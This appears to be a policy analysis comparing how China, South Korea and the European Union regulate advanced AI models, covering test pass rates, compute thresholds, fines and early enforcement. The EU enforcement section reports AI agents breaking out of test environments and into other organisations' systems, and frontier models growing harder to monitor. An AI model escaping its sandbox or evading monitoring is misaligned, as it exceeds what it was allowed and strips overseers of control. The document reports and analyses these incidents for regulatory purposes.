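These pass rates are averages, so a model can do very badly on one risk and still pass. The standard sets a minimum of 50 questions on the promotion of terrorism or extremism. If a developer writes 50 out of 2,000 and the model fails them all, those failures make up 2.5 per cent of the bank, well within the 10 per cent allowance. In the refusal test, the minimum of 20 terrorism questions out of 500 comes to 4 per cent, just within the limit.

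Finally, the developer files its algorithm and its assessment with the regulator's provincial office, which can run its own tests on the model before passing the case to the national office. The Measures call this a filing, but in practice it works much like a licence, because a public chatbot cannot lawfully launch until officials accept it. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process.

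The standard is formally a recommendation, and most of the question counts and the refusal rates appear in an appendix of reference methods. According to its introduction, however, it supports the filing process, so a developer that ignored it would probably have trouble getting its filing accepted. The American researchers who translated the standard are less sure about its stricter provisions, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models often. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei's cloud company helped to draft the standard.

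### What the Chinese tests leave out

Almost all of the 31 risks concern what a model writes. Eight, including subversion, separatism and pornography, come under "socialist core values", and nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial wrongs such as revealing trade secrets, seven are harms to individuals such as defamation, and the last two are inaccurate and useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A developer does not have to measure how well its model can find software flaws, help someone make a pathogen or evade human control.

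The standard contains some ordinary security requirements. Developers must audit their code, check models for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), and keep the computers that train a model separate from those that serve customers. These measures would make model weights harder to steal, but the standard does not set a level of protection for the weights.

Recent Chinese documents focus more on catastrophic risk. Experts drafted version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework under the internet regulator's guidance. Published in September 2025, it warns that models could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and that people could lose control of AI. Two months earlier, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, had proposed a framework with "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines"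 to serve as early warnings. Both frameworks are voluntary, and neither adds any questions to the tests that developers must pass.

### The amended Cybersecurity Law

The Interim Measures contain few penalties of their own, so officials apply those in the parent laws. Where those laws don't cover a violation, officials can issue a warning, order a correction and, if the company refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have it blocked. China's legislature amended the most relevant parent law, the Cybersecurity Law, in October 2025.

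The changes took effect on 1 January 2026 and raised the maximum fine for the most serious breaches to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. Companies can face this fine if they fail to stop the spread of prohibited content and the results are especially grave. The amended law also mentions AI for the first time, in a new article that commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article does not require developers to carry out testing, but it gives the regulator a firmer basis for introducing such a requirement.

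### South Korea's threshold and its small fines

South Korea's legislature passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026 together with a presidential decree that supplies most of the technical detail. The Act mainly requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, take precautions with "high-impact" systems in fields such as medicine, and manage the risks of the most powerful models.

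The decree sets the threshold for the last group at 10^26 training operations. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, an American government guide for exporters, also lists the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights as criteria. The chatbot in the example falls below the compute threshold, so its developer would have to inform users but would not have the safety duties meant for frontier models.

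A developer above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. According to a summary by the law firm Cooley, *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the developer may also have to adopt a risk management plan and measures to protect users. The Act requires the developer to report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that Korean officials described these safety duties as a world first. The claim holds only if the European Union is excluded, because its duties for advanced models had applied since August 2025.

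The Act also applies to developers outside Korea. A developer with no office in the country must appoint a local representative for the ministry to contact if its total revenue was at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, its AI services earned at least 10 billion won, or it averages a million Korean users a day.

The maximum fine is only 30 million won, according to Park (2026), or about $20,000. According to AlgeriaTech, the listed offences include failing to notify users, having no local representative, and ignoring a corrective order, but not failing to manage a model's risks. A developer with a careless risk plan would therefore not be fined unless the ministry ordered it to improve the plan and it refused. The power to order a company to suspend a service is a much stronger threat to a large developer than the fine.

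For now the ministry is not imposing even these fines. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves. It did promise a grace period of at least a year. According to the International Trade Administration's guide, the ministry will generally put off investigations as well as fines, except where AI causes serious harm such as a death. AlgeriaTech, a less reliable source on this, reports that only the fines are on hold. Both accounts may be partly right, because the ministry still has the legal power to investigate but has chosen to use it rarely.

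IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite*, an essay from an association of privacy professionals, quotes official documents in which the ministry aimed for an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The essay's title is a fair description of 2026, but it goes too far if the ministry starts enforcing the Act in 2027. There is little public evidence of whether companies have used the past year to prepare.

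### Who has to comply in Europe

The chatbot's developer faces its heaviest duties in the European Union. Under the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", a danger of large-scale harm across the Union. The developer must notify the European Commission, the Union's executive, within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will.

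A provider can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the provider would have to show from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the duties stay in place.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. It can use this power on dangerous small models, but someone has to identify them first, because their developers have no duty to announce them.

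A developer of a model with systemic risk has four main duties under Article 55 of the Act. It must evaluate the model, including by red-teaming, assess and reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and give the model and the machines it runs on an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. The Act covers the risks that the Chinese standard leaves out. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyber offence among them, along with manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

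### The Code of Practice

Words such as "adequate" are imprecise, so the Commission had a Code of Practice written to explain how developers could comply. Thirteen independent experts drafted it after hearing from about 1,000 organisations and individuals, according to PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Final AI Code of Practice to Guide Compliance*. The code appeared in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last chapter is relevant only to developers of models with systemic risk.

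The Code sets deadlines for the duty to report serious incidents. A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model's weights, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for lesser but still serious harm.

A signatory has to state which attackers its security is meant to withstand. These must include outside criminals, the company's own staff and any others it expects, so a developer that did not expect foreign intelligence services could plan weaker security. The Code also asks signatories to send the AI Office a report on each model's risks, normally by the time of release, but they do not have to wait for the Office to approve it.

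OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the voluntary Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Like any company that doesn't sign, Meta must still comply with the Act and show the Commission by other means that it does, which could take more work than following the Code.

### From a cooperative year to the first formal requests

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the Commission's approach during that year as very cooperative. He represents model developers in Europe, so he saw the process from their side.

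Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and ask a developer to correct a fault. If that is not enough, it can restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit's staff at 36, only slightly more than CAISI has in the United States.

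The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 developers, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

OpenAI and Anthropic received more questions because their agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the requests to advanced developers covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out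 of.

The Commission later asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the Union, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). American officials do not get such answers under the White House accord.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or January 2027. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced a fine under these powers.

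### Does the Act cover a failed test?

The first case may depend on the AI Act's exemption for research, testing or development of a model before its developer puts it on the market. The agents broke out during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents.

People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This argument is strongest if the model was already on sale in Europe when it broke out, since a developer must keep assessing a model for as long as it offers it. It is weaker if nobody outside the company had used the model. A developer could reply that testing is meant to reveal dangerous behaviour, and that fining companies for what they find might make them test less thoroughly. But the exemption exists to let researchers experiment freely, and a test is no longer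 only an experiment once the model breaks into another company's servers.

If the Commission loses this argument, the Act would have much the same gap for unreleased models as the American order of June 2026 and China's Interim Measures.

The Commission also depends heavily on what developers tell it. Campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained about this in an open letter that Uuk summarises. They want the Union to be able to check claims about training compute and test results itself. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, adds that developers decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public list of such choices so that the AI Office could compare developers. Hungary has suggested placing European safety staff inside the laboratories,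 which would help with both problems if the companies let them in.

### The three systems compared

| | China | South Korea | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a model under the main safety rules | Offering it to the public, if it could influence opinion | More than 10^26 training operations, plus two other criteria | More than 10^25 training operations, or designation |
| Official acceptance before launch | Required | Not required | Not required |
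| Maximum fine | 10 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law, more for misuse of personal data | 30 million won, on hold until at least January 2027 | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |
| Who can change the technical detail | Ministries and a standards committee | The President and cabinet, by decree | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object |
| Who can repeal the parent law | The national legislature | The National Assembly | Parliament and the member states |

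Of the three fines, only the European one would noticeably affect a large developer's accounts. Fines matter less in China, where officials can keep a product off the market. This power makes the Chinese system the strictest of the three for the developer of the imagined chatbot, even though officials there ask the fewest questions about catastrophic risk.

### How quickly the rules have changed

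The record so far does not support the claim that binding AI rules are slow to revise, although critics often argue that the technology will overtake any rule before officials can revise it. China's regulator narrowed the Interim Measures within three months of publishing the draft. The technical rules beneath them were first drafted in October 2023. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published them as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) in February 2024, and they became a full national standard in April 2025. The revisions added a check on the security of the hardware and software that models depend on, and more detail on personal and copyrighted data.

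South Korea's ministry opened its draft decree for comment on 12 November 2025, and the final version was in force 71 days later. The government can change the 10^26 threshold by decree, without going back to the legislature.

The European Commission can adjust its threshold through a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects, normally within three months. *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the Act's text, gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for adjusting the threshold. The Commission can also revise its criteria for designating models below the threshold.

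Even the European statute was amended quickly. The Commission proposed a package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, in November 2025, and they were in the official text by the end of July 2026. They postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for systems built into regulated products now apply from August 2028. The package also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It did not change the timetable for the duties on general-purpose models.

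But quick revision has not always kept the rules up to date. China's national standard has the same 31 risks and main pass rates as the February 2024 version, although models have since become good at hacking. The largest European change was a delay that companies had lobbied for. In these cases officials had the power to update the safety tests but used it mainly for other purposes. The critics' worry about outdated rules is therefore partly justified, even though their explanation is wrong.

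Chinese ministries could withdraw the Interim Measures on their own, but the laws they are based on would remain. In Europe, only the Commission can normally propose repealing the AI Act, and both Parliament and the Council would have to agree. The Korean Act has already remained in place through a change of governing party. The legislature passed it while the conservative Yoon Suk Yeol was suspended from the presidency, and it took effect under Lee Jae-myung of the rival Democratic Party. Lee's government renamed the Act's central committee the "National AI Strategy Committee", which the IAPP essay describes as a shift from oversight to growth.

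A government that dislikes such a law may be able to leave it unenforced instead of repealing it. The Korean ministry set a grace period of "at least" one year, so in January 2027 it can extend the period without a vote in the National Assembly.
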